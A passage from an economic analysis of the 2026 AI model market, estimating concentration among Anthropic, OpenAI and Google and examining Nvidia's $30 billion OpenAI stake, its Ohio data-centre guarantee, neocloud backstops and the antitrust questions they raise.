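| Anthropic | $17 billion | 53.1% | 2,822 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 31.3% | 977 |
| Google (assumed) | $3 billion | 9.4% | 88 |
| All others (assumed) | $2 billion | 6.3% | 0 to 39 |
| Total | $32 billion | 100% | About 3,890 to 3,930 |

The guess about Google's revenue matters little. If Google were the only other seller, the index would be at least about 3,480 however much Google earned. With Google at $3 billion, the index would fall below the US threshold of 1,800 only if many small developers together earned more than $17 billion a quarter.

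The two leaders also record revenue differently. According to Epoch AI, when a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If Anthropic's revenue were $14 billion under OpenAI's method, the index would be about 3,650 and Anthropic would still lead.

### Why other measures put other companies first

Two widely quoted surveys of business spending each come from a venture capital firm that invests in the company it ranks first. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first in enterprises' spending on APIs, the connections through which a company's own software calls a model. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of enterprises' spending. The a16z survey is older, from before Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026, and the third-quarter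 revenue figures support Menlo's ranking. Menlo's exact percentages are less reliable than its ranking because they come from a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

Ramp sells expense-management software, so it can see what its customers pay. Its economist Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many of them paid each developer in October. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platform 162 enterprises mainly use to run AI agents. The consumer figures are the weakest in the table because their source, AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled*, reports app-tracking data second-hand.

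| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as estimated above | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | 31% | 9% |
| Enterprise API spending, per Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Businesses that pay the developer, per Kharazian | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Main platform for agents, per Marshall | August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Consumer apps, per AlgeriaTech | Early 2026 | Not given | About 45% | Over 25% |

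Ramp's figures count each business once, regardless of how much it spends, which makes the two leaders look nearly equal. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200. Those top firms provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, so a developer could keep most of its business revenue even if it lost most of its business customers.

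Google does badly in any count of payments. Only 4.7 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Google for AI in February, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, but Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its office software, so much of Gemini's use isn't recorded as a payment for AI. Counts of payments also leave out free users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. OpenAI has a little over 100 million paying users.

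Counts of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, favour cheap models. In July 2026, list prices ran from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). If one company sells 100 million tokens at $50 a million and another sells 300 million at $12, the second has 75 percent of the tokens but 42 percent of the revenue. Token rankings also often rely on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models but covers only a small part of the market. Figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, imply that the whole marketplace handles about 160 trillion tokens a week, while Google's API alone handles nearly 32 billion a minute, or about 320 trillion a week.

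Price differences also explain why Chinese developers have a larger share of use than of spending. They lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Open models handle 19 percent of US enterprises' tokens but receive 4 percent of their spending on models, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens against $0.70 for closed ones. Of that spending on open models, 岳 reports, 61 percent goes to Moonshot AI's Kimi, 15 percent to DeepSeek, 11 percent to Zhipu's GLM and 3 percent to Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's Llama gets 7 percent, or about 0.3 percent of all spending on models. The open segment's HHI is therefore about 4,100, slightly higher than the whole market's.

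These percentages understate the influence of Meta and the Chinese developers. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers may pay the developer nothing, and Meta puts its models into apps funded by advertising. The survey also leaves out customers in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its models.

Concentration has risen in the business market and fallen in the consumer market. Menlo put the 2025 shares of enterprise API spending at 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google, which together contribute 2,770 points to the HHI. The 2026 shares contribute 4,067. Among consumer apps, ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to about 45 percent in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 percent to over 25 percent. Their combined contribution fell from about 4,990 points to 2,650. Google already reaches most consumers through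 its search engine and Android phones, and can offer them Gemini for free. Businesses that want an agent to write software seem to care more about how well it works.

### How training costs favour large developers

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on training and research, plus $100 to serve each user. With 100 million users, the average cost is $60 + $100 = $160 per user. With 20 million users, it is $300 + $100 = $400. At a price of $200, the larger developer earns $4 billion and the smaller one loses $4 billion, even if their models are equally good.

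A developer in this example needs 60 million users to break even at $200, so a market of 120 million has room for two developers. If the market doubles to 240 million, there is room for four, but only if the cost of a competitive model stays the same. If the leaders respond to the bigger market by spending $12 billion a year on better models, and rivals must match them to keep customers, there is again room for only two.

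The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where firms compete by spending on quality, a growing market can stay concentrated because the cost of keeping up grows with it. The 2026 figures fit his account. Menlo estimates that enterprises' spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in a year to $177 billion, and that the share going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 percent over the same period. Menlo also estimates that annual spending on developing models is $102.5 billion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

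Sutton's theory would fit this market less well if developers could do without the best model. Some can, because many tasks don't need it. But the newest and most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5 percent of the spending that Ramp tracked in October, slightly more than in September.

### Whether newcomers can challenge the leaders

A concentrated market may still have low prices if it is contestable. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig showed in 1982 that even a monopolist must keep its prices down if customers switch readily and a newcomer can enter, undercut it and leave again without losing what it spent.

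Business customers switch readily. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of moving between the two companies' models as minimal, and many firms don't need to move because they pay for both. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid for some AI service, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. Kharazian's earlier *Anthropic's breakout month* put this overlap at 16 percent, up from 8 percent the year before.

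No AI developer has kept the lead for long. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes OpenAI as looking unstoppable until autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini models overtook it. By spring 2026 Anthropic led in enterprise revenue, thanks to its coding tool. In April it also passed OpenAI in the share of businesses paying for its products through Ramp, by 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month and began to close the gap. In late October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index, but three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first.

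All these changes took place among the same three companies, so they show rivalry but are little evidence of whether new companies can enter the market. Taking the lead also did not always bring customers. Google's share of enterprise API spending fell by more than half during the year, even though it led over the winter.

The best example of a new competitor is SpaceXAI, which SpaceX formed after buying Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. Fewer than 2 percent of businesses on Ramp paid xAI in February, while 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points from September. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down. But SpaceXAI has what Kharazian calls an "immense compute advantage", and few other newcomers have an owner like SpaceX to pay for one.

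Open-weight models also put pressure on the leaders' prices. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, so a developer can charge a premium for a new ability only during those months. After that, customers can get something similar for little more than the cost of running it. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Prices on Ramp fell by 21 percent in one month, though cheaper computing accounts for part of any such fall.

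Falling prices make it cheap to match last year's models, but the cost of building this year's best one keeps rising. A newcomer that only matches last year's leader must sell where prices are collapsing. To earn higher prices, it must spend as much as the leaders, and it cannot recover that money if its model disappoints. Baumol and colleagues' theory assumes that entrants face no such sunk costs.

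Scarce computing capacity is a second barrier, and it affects the leaders too. In spring 2026, demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was so high that the service deteriorated and the company limited each customer's usage. Developers went back to OpenAI, which had new capacity coming, according to Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*. Anthropic has since signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. The total is about eleven times its annual revenue at the October rate, and about half of it falls due by the end of 2030. As with Nvidia's memory orders, such reservations leave less for newcomers unless suppliers build more. The commitments also expose Anthropic to competition because its customers are free to leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company with such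 large fixed payments can't easily give up customers to keep its prices high.

The hardest barrier to measure is the leaders' unreleased work. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell. If so, comparisons of public models understate how far behind the open-weight developers are. Rivals cannot train their own models on an unreleased model's answers, but its owner can use it to help develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A lead that speeds up research would be much harder to overturn than the leads of the past year. So far there is little sign of this in market shares, and an unreleased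 model brings in no sales.

### What economists predicted

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. In the numerical example above, one developer serving all 120 million users would have an average cost of $150, against $200 if two developers split them. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Vipra and Korinek described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but warned that economies of scale could still tip the market towards one of them. They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of the supply chain.

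The 2026 data support the direction of the first prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI together raised their share of enterprise API spending from 67 to 86 percent in a year. But the market has moved towards two firms, and the 2026 leader was well behind in 2024. Scarce computing may be part of the reason. The theory assumes that the leader can serve every customer who wants its product, and in spring 2026 Anthropic could not. The shortage keeps newcomers out, but it has also stopped the leader from taking the whole market. That limit on the leader will weaken as more data centres open.

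The evidence on vertical integration is mixed. Google, which does everything from chip design to consumer apps, has gained consumers but lost ground among businesses to two developers that rent most of their computing power.

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj made a similar forecast for different reasons. They expected a few established companies to dominate because those companies control what a developer needs besides a good model, such as computing power and access to customers. They thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its competitors. Meta did this for a time with Llama. By 2026, most of US enterprises' spending on open models went to Chinese start-ups, which few people expected in 2024. The forecast of a concentrated market has been more accurate, although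 the two leading sellers are young companies that the established ones helped to fund.

That funding makes it hard to tell whether the market can support two leading firms. In a natural monopoly, the weaker firm eventually leaves because it can't cover its costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150 to −109 percent, so it may become profitable as it grows. Until then, it needs outside money to keep competing. If a chip vendor supplies some of that money, the vendor may be keeping the market for models less concentrated than it would otherwise be.

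## Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and its guarantees

Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It later agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead, and in August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments for a data centre campus in Ohio. OpenAI has kept ordering from other chip vendors, but in return for the guarantee, the Ohio campus will host Nvidia hardware almost exclusively.

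### From $100 billion to $30 billion

The September 2025 plan was a letter of intent, which sets out a proposed deal without committing either company to it. OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (the industry measures large data centres by the electricity they draw), and Nvidia would invest in stages as each gigawatt came into use. A month earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $350 billion in sales, and its investment would equal up to 29% of that amount.

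A few weeks later, Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Says There’s No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed* that the plan might never become a final agreement, and the original version was never finalized. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It also said it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training. In March Huang said the $100 billion investment was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. At Huang's 2025 estimate, 5 gigawatts are worth $175 billion to Nvidia, so its $30 billion investment equals about 17 cents per dollar of those sales.

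Nvidia seems to have paid for its OpenAI investment in instalments. Nvidia (2026) reports net additions to its shareholdings in private companies of $31.0 billion for the half-year to July 2026. Of this, $13.1 billion came in the second quarter, which leaves $17.9 billion for the quarter to April. These totals cover all the private companies it invested in. Nvidia had also promised to invest another $25 billion in the equity of model developers, firms that finance data centres and other private companies, with $18 billion due by January 2027. The accounts do not break these sums down by recipient, so it is unknown how much Nvidia still owes OpenAI.

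| Date | Event | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Letter of intent | Up to $100 billion for 10 gigawatts | Companies' announcement |
| February 2026 | Share purchase | $30 billion | OpenAI's announcement |
| July 2026 | Talks on an Ohio guarantee | $250 billion for 10 gigawatts | Press reports |
| August 2026 | Signed Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts | Nvidia's filing |

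### How the Ohio guarantee works

SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the campus in Pike County, Ohio, and will lease it to OpenAI. A landlord that borrows tens of billions of dollars to build for one tenant has to persuade lenders that the tenant will still be paying rent in 20 years. That is hard with OpenAI because of its heavy losses. Nvidia's guarantee lets the lenders rely on Nvidia's credit as well. As a hypothetical example, cutting the interest rate on a $10 billion loan from 9 to 6 percent would save $300 million a year.

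The guarantee covers the site, its electricity and the building without the computers, which the industry calls land, power and shell. According to Nvidia's filing, construction has nine phases, and the guarantee for each phase takes effect when that phase's lease begins. The first lease begins in fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028). The guaranteed amount then falls over the 20-year lease. Nvidia pays only after certain defaults by the tenant, and it covers only defined portions of the lease and power payments. Its obligation ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site "will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure, subject to limited exceptions".

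Dina (2026), in early press coverage titled *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reported that Nvidia was guaranteeing the value of the data centres rather than OpenAI's rent. Under that kind of guarantee, Nvidia would lose money if the buildings turned out to be worth less than expected, even if the tenant had always paid. The later filing instead ties Nvidia's payments to the tenant's default.

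Press reports had pointed to a much larger commitment. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described talks in late July about a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, along with $350 billion of financing for chips. By mid-August the guarantee was below $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, attributed the reduction to Kress's doubts about the deal (relayed in Dina, 2026, *‘I don’t even need you guys’*) and worry over how investors would view the liability (relayed in Central News Agency, 2026, *營收分成引疑慮 傳輝達暫停AI雲端融資計畫部分交易*).

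Nvidia's cut to the guarantee was largely a postponement. The guarantee it signed covers fewer gigawatts than the one under discussion in July, but the amount per gigawatt is nearly the same, at $24.7 billion compared with $25 billion. Nvidia also kept an option, at its sole discretion, to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. At the same rate, this would add $94 billion and bring the total to roughly $199 billion. The signed guarantee and the option together match the size of the campus that OpenAI has contracted for, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts at up to about 8 gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due by 2028.

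Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe under all of them had risen to $118 billion, from $108.5 billion in the July accounts, while OpenAI's part stayed at $105 billion. The value of a guarantee depends on the guarantor's credit, and Nvidia's came into question in late November. Morales (2026), in *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*, reports that S&P was concerned about the independence of Nvidia's board. A downgrade would not cancel the guarantee, but it could lead lenders in Ohio to charge more.

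### Shares as a hidden price cut

When a vendor buys shares in a customer, the effect on the price the customer pays for chips depends on what the shares are worth. Suppose, using the proportions in the letter of intent, that a customer buys $35 billion of chips and the vendor pays $10 billion for shares in the customer. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the customer has paid full price for its chips, and the only benefit to it is that raising money was easier. If the shares are worth $7 billion, the vendor has overpaid by $3 billion, so the customer has in effect paid $32 billion for its chips, a discount of about 9 percent that leaves the list price unchanged for other buyers.

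The table also shows the vendor's profit, assuming the chips cost a quarter of their price to make (a 75 percent gross margin).

| True value of the shares | Effective price of the chips | Change in price | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $38 billion | 9% rise | $29.25 billion |
| $10 billion | $35 billion | None | $26.25 billion |
| $7 billion | $32 billion | 9% cut | $23.25 billion |
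| Nothing | $25 billion | 29% cut | $16.25 billion |

The top row could arise in a shortage, when a customer might sell its shares too cheaply to get chips sooner. The investment would then be a hidden surcharge on the chips. The bottom row shows why a vendor with Nvidia's margins can afford to take risks with its customers' shares. Even if the shares turn out to be worthless, the vendor earns $16 billion, provided nobody else would have bought the chips.

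A discount for selected customers costs a seller much less than a general one. In the October 2026 quarter, a 9 percent price cut for all data centre customers would have cost Nvidia over $9 billion. EconoTimes reports Kress's estimate that the leading AI developers will provide about 15 percent of data centre revenue in 2026. At that share, the same cut for them alone would have cost about $1.4 billion. Michael Brennan, Vojislav Maksimovic and Josef Zechner showed in *Vendor Financing* (1988) that a seller with market power can gain by lending on generous terms, because the loans act as a discount only for customers who need to borrow.

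The discount also doesn't appear in Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia records the full $35 billion there and puts any loss on the shares under "Other income, net". Its gross margin would be 75 percent, although the margin on the effective price of $32 billion is 72.7 percent. The steady margins of the past three years therefore show that Nvidia's stated prices held up, but not whether every customer paid them.

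The limited evidence mostly suggests that Nvidia did not overpay for its OpenAI shares. In the first half of fiscal 2027 Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of net gains on its shareholdings, and by the end of July its holdings in private companies had accumulated $9.1 billion of unrealised gains against $250 million of losses and write-downs. But private companies have no daily share price, so Nvidia revalues these holdings when a comparable sale takes place, often in a new funding round, and chip vendors provide much of the money in such rounds. SoftBank, which owns the company developing the Ohio campus, and Amazon, which sells computing to OpenAI, bought shares in the same round as Nvidia. Financial investors with nothing to sell to OpenAI also joined before the round closed, which is better evidence of a fair price, although they put in far less money. They were willing to buy $12 billion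 of shares at that price, but might not have bought another $30 billion.

Guarantees can also act as discounts. At $35 billion a gigawatt, the 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would bring Nvidia about $149 billion of hardware sales. If OpenAI had a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and Nvidia would then have to pay half of the guarantee's maximum, the expected cost would be $5.25 billion, equivalent to a 3.5 percent price cut. Nvidia might lose less than a bank in the same position, because it knows which other companies want its chips and could help the landlord find a new tenant. In that case, part of the benefit to OpenAI would cost Nvidia nothing, and the guarantee would be better described as useful insurance than as a discount.

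In November 2025 Nvidia responded to critics of its financing by telling analysts that its strategic investments were a small portion of its revenue. That was true at the time, but the share has since grown. Net additions to its private shareholdings rose from 1 percent of revenue in the half-year to July 2025 to 17 percent in the same period a year later.

### The claim that financing kept chip prices high

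The Wall Street Journal published two articles on Nvidia's financing in mid-November 2026, both based largely on unnamed sources. By then Huang had resigned and Kress was interim chief executive. According to Dina's account of the second article, Huang told the finance team in the summer that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. Nvidia had launched a financing programme for neoclouds in July. About a month later, Huang and Kress began to question the return on some deals, and by the end of August Nvidia had shrunk its commitment in Ohio and paused others. Reuters' *Colette Kress, The CFO Who Challenged Huang's Bets, is Nvidia's Interim CEO* (2026) cites two sources of its own who described Kress as a counterweight to Huang, so the Journal isn't the only source for their disagreement.

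The claim about prices is less certain, because the outlets that summarised the first article disagree over what it said. TechSpot says the Journal reported that Nvidia sought more deals to keep prices high during an oversupply of wafers. In *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, Tangermann (2026) says the Journal reported only that Huang turned to smaller customers to use up the stock, and describes the idea that Nvidia inflated prices as speculation that followed. TechSpot itself also suggests, based on a story Huang told in Berlin about a soup seller with more customers than soup, that the financing raised prices by making demand look stronger than it was.

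Some of these accounts treat two opposite strategies as one. Nvidia would create artificial scarcity by selling fewer chips than it could, whereas financing new customers, as the Journal reportedly described it, would let Nvidia sell more chips without lowering the price. Only the financing strategy follows from the arithmetic of the hidden price cut.

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips, and customers with their own money will buy 80 of them at $40,000 each. To sell those customers all 100, Nvidia would have to lower the price to $36,000, for total revenue of $3.6 million. Or it could keep the price at $40,000 and finance a new customer to buy the remaining 20, for revenue of $4 million minus the cost of the financing. Nvidia earns more this way if the financing costs less than $20,000 for each of those 20 chips. The other customers pay $4,000 more per chip than they would have after a general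 price cut. All 100 chips are used, and the strategy doesn't require deceiving anyone about demand.

This strategy makes sense only if the vendor has chips left over at the current price, and the evidence is mixed. Nvidia's stock of raw materials tripled from $3.8 billion in January 2026 to $11.3 billion in July, which fits the report of an "avalanche" of components, but a company preparing to launch a new generation of chips would also stock up. Its stock of finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion over the same period, so completed chips were not piling up at Nvidia itself. Tangermann also cites the critic Ed Zitron's claim that around half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. If those are customers' warehouses, Nvidia's inventory would not include them. Nvidia also raised its commitments to suppliers by another $111 billion in the quarter after it supposedly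 had too many components, which is odd for a company facing a glut, unless the new orders were for later years.

The Ohio guarantee could not help use up that stock, because the first phase opens in fiscal 2029 and wafers ordered for 2026 would be obsolete by then. If financing did absorb a surplus in 2026, it did so through support for neoclouds, and perhaps through share purchases that gave customers cash immediately.

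Prices also did not obviously weaken after Nvidia pulled back. Its revenue rose by a fifth in the October quarter, and its gross margin barely changed. Huang told neocloud executives in Berlin that month that they should charge their customers more, and reportedly added, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" His remarks are consistent with a shortage, although they may have been bluster. Orders also take months to turn into revenue, so the effect of less financing might not appear until 2027. Investors were still uncertain at the end of November. The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* (2026) reports continuing fears of a chip glut, but also a rally in Nvidia's shares over Huang's reinstatement. His return made the further cuts that the Journal had expected from Kress less certain.

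The Journal's reporting is good evidence that Nvidia used financing to find new buyers, and that its executives doubted whether this paid off. It is weaker evidence that the financing raised prices, which can't be shown without knowing what Nvidia would have charged otherwise.

### Whether OpenAI gets better terms than its rivals

The antitrust argument against the OpenAI deals is that Nvidia would give better prices or earlier deliveries to a customer it has funded, and that the customer would then have less reason to buy other vendors' chips. As a result, rival developers would pay more or wait longer for computing, and rival chip makers would lose a buyer large enough to support a new product. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust scholar at Vanderbilt University, warned soon after the letter of intent that the two companies' financial interest in each other's success gave Nvidia a reason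 to treat OpenAI's competitors worse. Nvidia replied that every customer would remain a top priority, with or without an equity stake.

Like most small stakes, Nvidia's shares in OpenAI give it almost no reason on their own to sacrifice profit to help OpenAI. At the price of the 2026 funding round, $30 billion bought about 3.5 percent of OpenAI, so OpenAI's value would have to rise by more than $28 to make up for each $1 of profit that Nvidia gave up.

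The guarantee gives Nvidia a much larger financial interest in OpenAI's survival. Once all nine phases are open, a one-percentage-point rise in OpenAI's chance of default could cost Nvidia up to about $1 billion, while a 1 percent fall in the value of its OpenAI shares would cost it $300 million. If chips are still scarce in 2029, sending some to OpenAI rather than to a competitor would protect Nvidia from having to pay OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's 2025 reply about equity stakes doesn't address this incentive because it predates the guarantee.

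Nvidia has since pointed to its broader customer base. In announcing its July 2026 results, Nvidia (2026) contrasted the previous year, when "one lab alone was driving the buildout", with "multiple frontier labs scaling in parallel". Nvidia may also offer similar terms to OpenAI's competitors. EconoTimes has reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for a data centre that the neocloud Nscale planned for Anthropic. If the largest developers all get guarantees, the smaller developers that get none will be at a disadvantage.

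The US Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 bars a seller from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where that may harm competition, but it would be hard to apply to Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. The Act covers sales of goods, not leases or services, and OpenAI rents most of its computing. A plaintiff would also have to prove that Nvidia overpaid for its shares, which would make the investment a form of discount. Nvidia might then defend the discount by pointing to the warrants that AMD gave OpenAI, because the Act allows a seller to match a rival's offer in good faith.

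### Whether OpenAI buys less from other vendors

OpenAI's orders are the best evidence against the argument. Two weeks after the letter of intent, it agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. A week after that, it announced 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom. In January 2026 it signed a contract worth more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of capacity from Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for fast inference. These three deals total 16.75 gigawatts, compared with 10 in the letter of intent and 5 in the February 2026 announcement. As part of the February round, OpenAI also committed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium capacity, and it plans to buy Google's TPUs as well.

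The totals come from announcements rather than deliveries, and the first AMD and Broadcom systems were due only in the second half of 2026. OpenAI also uses many Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so the gigawatts do not show how it divides its spending among chip vendors. AMD had to offer OpenAI part of its equity to win the order. This could reflect vigorous competition for a large customer, or the high cost of selling chips to a company that Nvidia is funding.

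The conditions attached to the money matter more than the amount. OpenAI could spend Nvidia's $30 billion on Broadcom's chips, and an investment without conditions may even help rival vendors by making their customer solvent. Under the plan in the letter of intent, by contrast, each further $10 billion would have arrived only after OpenAI had installed another gigawatt of Nvidia systems, so the investment would have worked like a loyalty rebate. If the shares Nvidia received for each $10 billion were worth only $7 billion, the $3 billion difference would have been a discount to OpenAI, and a rival competing for the next gigawatt would have had to beat Nvidia's list price by 9 percent to match it. Nvidia has given up that plan, which was the version of the investment most likely to concern a competition agency.

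A stricter form of the condition applies in Ohio. AMD and Broadcom cannot win a place at the site by offering discounts, except under limited exceptions that the filing does not describe. Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research (2026), described the campus as exclusively hosting Nvidia infrastructure under 20-year leases. Data centres replace their chips about every five years, so the arrangement could decide three or four rounds of purchases. The exclusivity may be much shorter if it ends when OpenAI earns a good credit rating and the guarantee lapses, but the filing does not specify whether it would end then.

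Nvidia has a reasonable justification for asking for exclusivity. It is guaranteeing the building's rent in order to sell chips, and it would have little reason to take that risk for a site filled with AMD chips. A court would weigh this justification against the harm to competition and ask whether a milder condition, such as a minimum purchase, would have been enough.

### Who could be harmed

The first legal test is how much of the market the exclusivity closes to rival chip makers. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld a 20-year contract under which a power company bought all of a plant's coal from one supplier, because the contract covered less than 1 percent of the market. Courts today rarely condemn exclusive dealing that covers less than about 30 percent of a market. If OpenAI fills the Ohio site over three years, it will buy about $50 billion of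 hardware a year, which is less than 7 percent of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028 and an even smaller share of the whole market. On its own, the Ohio contract is very unlikely to break the law.

A plaintiff would have a stronger case by challenging it together with similar contracts. Nvidia's staff seem to have seen this risk in the neocloud programme, under which Nvidia reportedly wanted to approve the neoclouds' customers. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), which relays reporting by the Journal and Reuters, says employees worried about antitrust scrutiny before Nvidia paused some of the deals. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the programme was still in place and "continues to evolve due to high demand".

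Harm to rival developers is hard to find so far. Anthropic, which relies partly on chips from Google and Amazon, overtook OpenAI in revenue in the same year that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Small developers have fewer alternatives to Nvidia. If computing makes up half of a small developer's costs and a competitor funded by Nvidia pays 9 percent less for chips, the competitor's total costs are up to 4.5 percent lower. That gap would seldom decide which company wins, but it would hurt the small developer most in the cheaper part of the market, where prices are already close to costs.

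Much of the remaining dispute is about whether anyone else would have financed these projects. In August 2026 Nvidia helped arrange for large US financial institutions to provide $500 billion to its customers. By 19 November none of the money had arrived, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (2026). Three months is a short time for loans of that size. But if the lenders are holding back because they don't trust the borrowers, Nvidia's guarantee probably makes it possible to build capacity that would not otherwise exist, which is the best argument in its favour.

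The same reluctance makes the guarantee harder for rivals to match. AMD can't simply send OpenAI to a bank for equivalent support, and a guarantee from a start-up like Cerebras would do little to reassure a landlord. *Nvidia underwrites its own demand* (Liang, 2026) relays investor Gavin Baker's view that Huang has built a formidable barrier to competitors, and suggests that Nvidia's underwriting may be harder to copy than its chips.

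## Nvidia's financial support for small AI cloud companies

Nvidia's filings list $36 billion of backstops for small AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds. The backstops protect neoclouds' lenders if the neoclouds can't rent out enough capacity. In July 2026 Nvidia began offering backstops through its AI Compute Partnership programme, in exchange for a share of the neoclouds' rental revenue. Less than two months later it reportedly paused some of the deals, after its own staff and some neoclouds objected to how much control it wanted. Nvidia can easily afford these sums, but the larger competition question is whether a chip vendor should decide which AI companies a cloud may serve.

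### CoreWeave

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner and grew into the best-known neocloud. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to its 2025 prospectus, and reached $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Despite this growth, it had an operating loss of $49 million that quarter, before paying $640 million in interest, according to *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon's cloud business earned 39.3 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in the same quarter. CoreWeave's interest payments would imply about $28 billion of debt at its latest borrowing rate of 9.12 percent, though its older loans carry other rates.

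CoreWeave borrows mainly through subsidiaries that own the chips and hold the customer contracts, and its lenders have a claim on both. The contracts are the better security because the chips can lose value faster than the loan is repaid. Suppose a lender advances $32,000 against a $40,000 chip and the borrower repays it in equal parts over six years. After two years the borrower owes $21,300. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip fell about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. If the chip's resale value fell as fast, the chip would be worth $17,200, and selling it would not cover the debt.

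Lenders therefore want neoclouds to have long contracts with customers that are certain to pay, which pushes them towards a few very large customers. Microsoft alone provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

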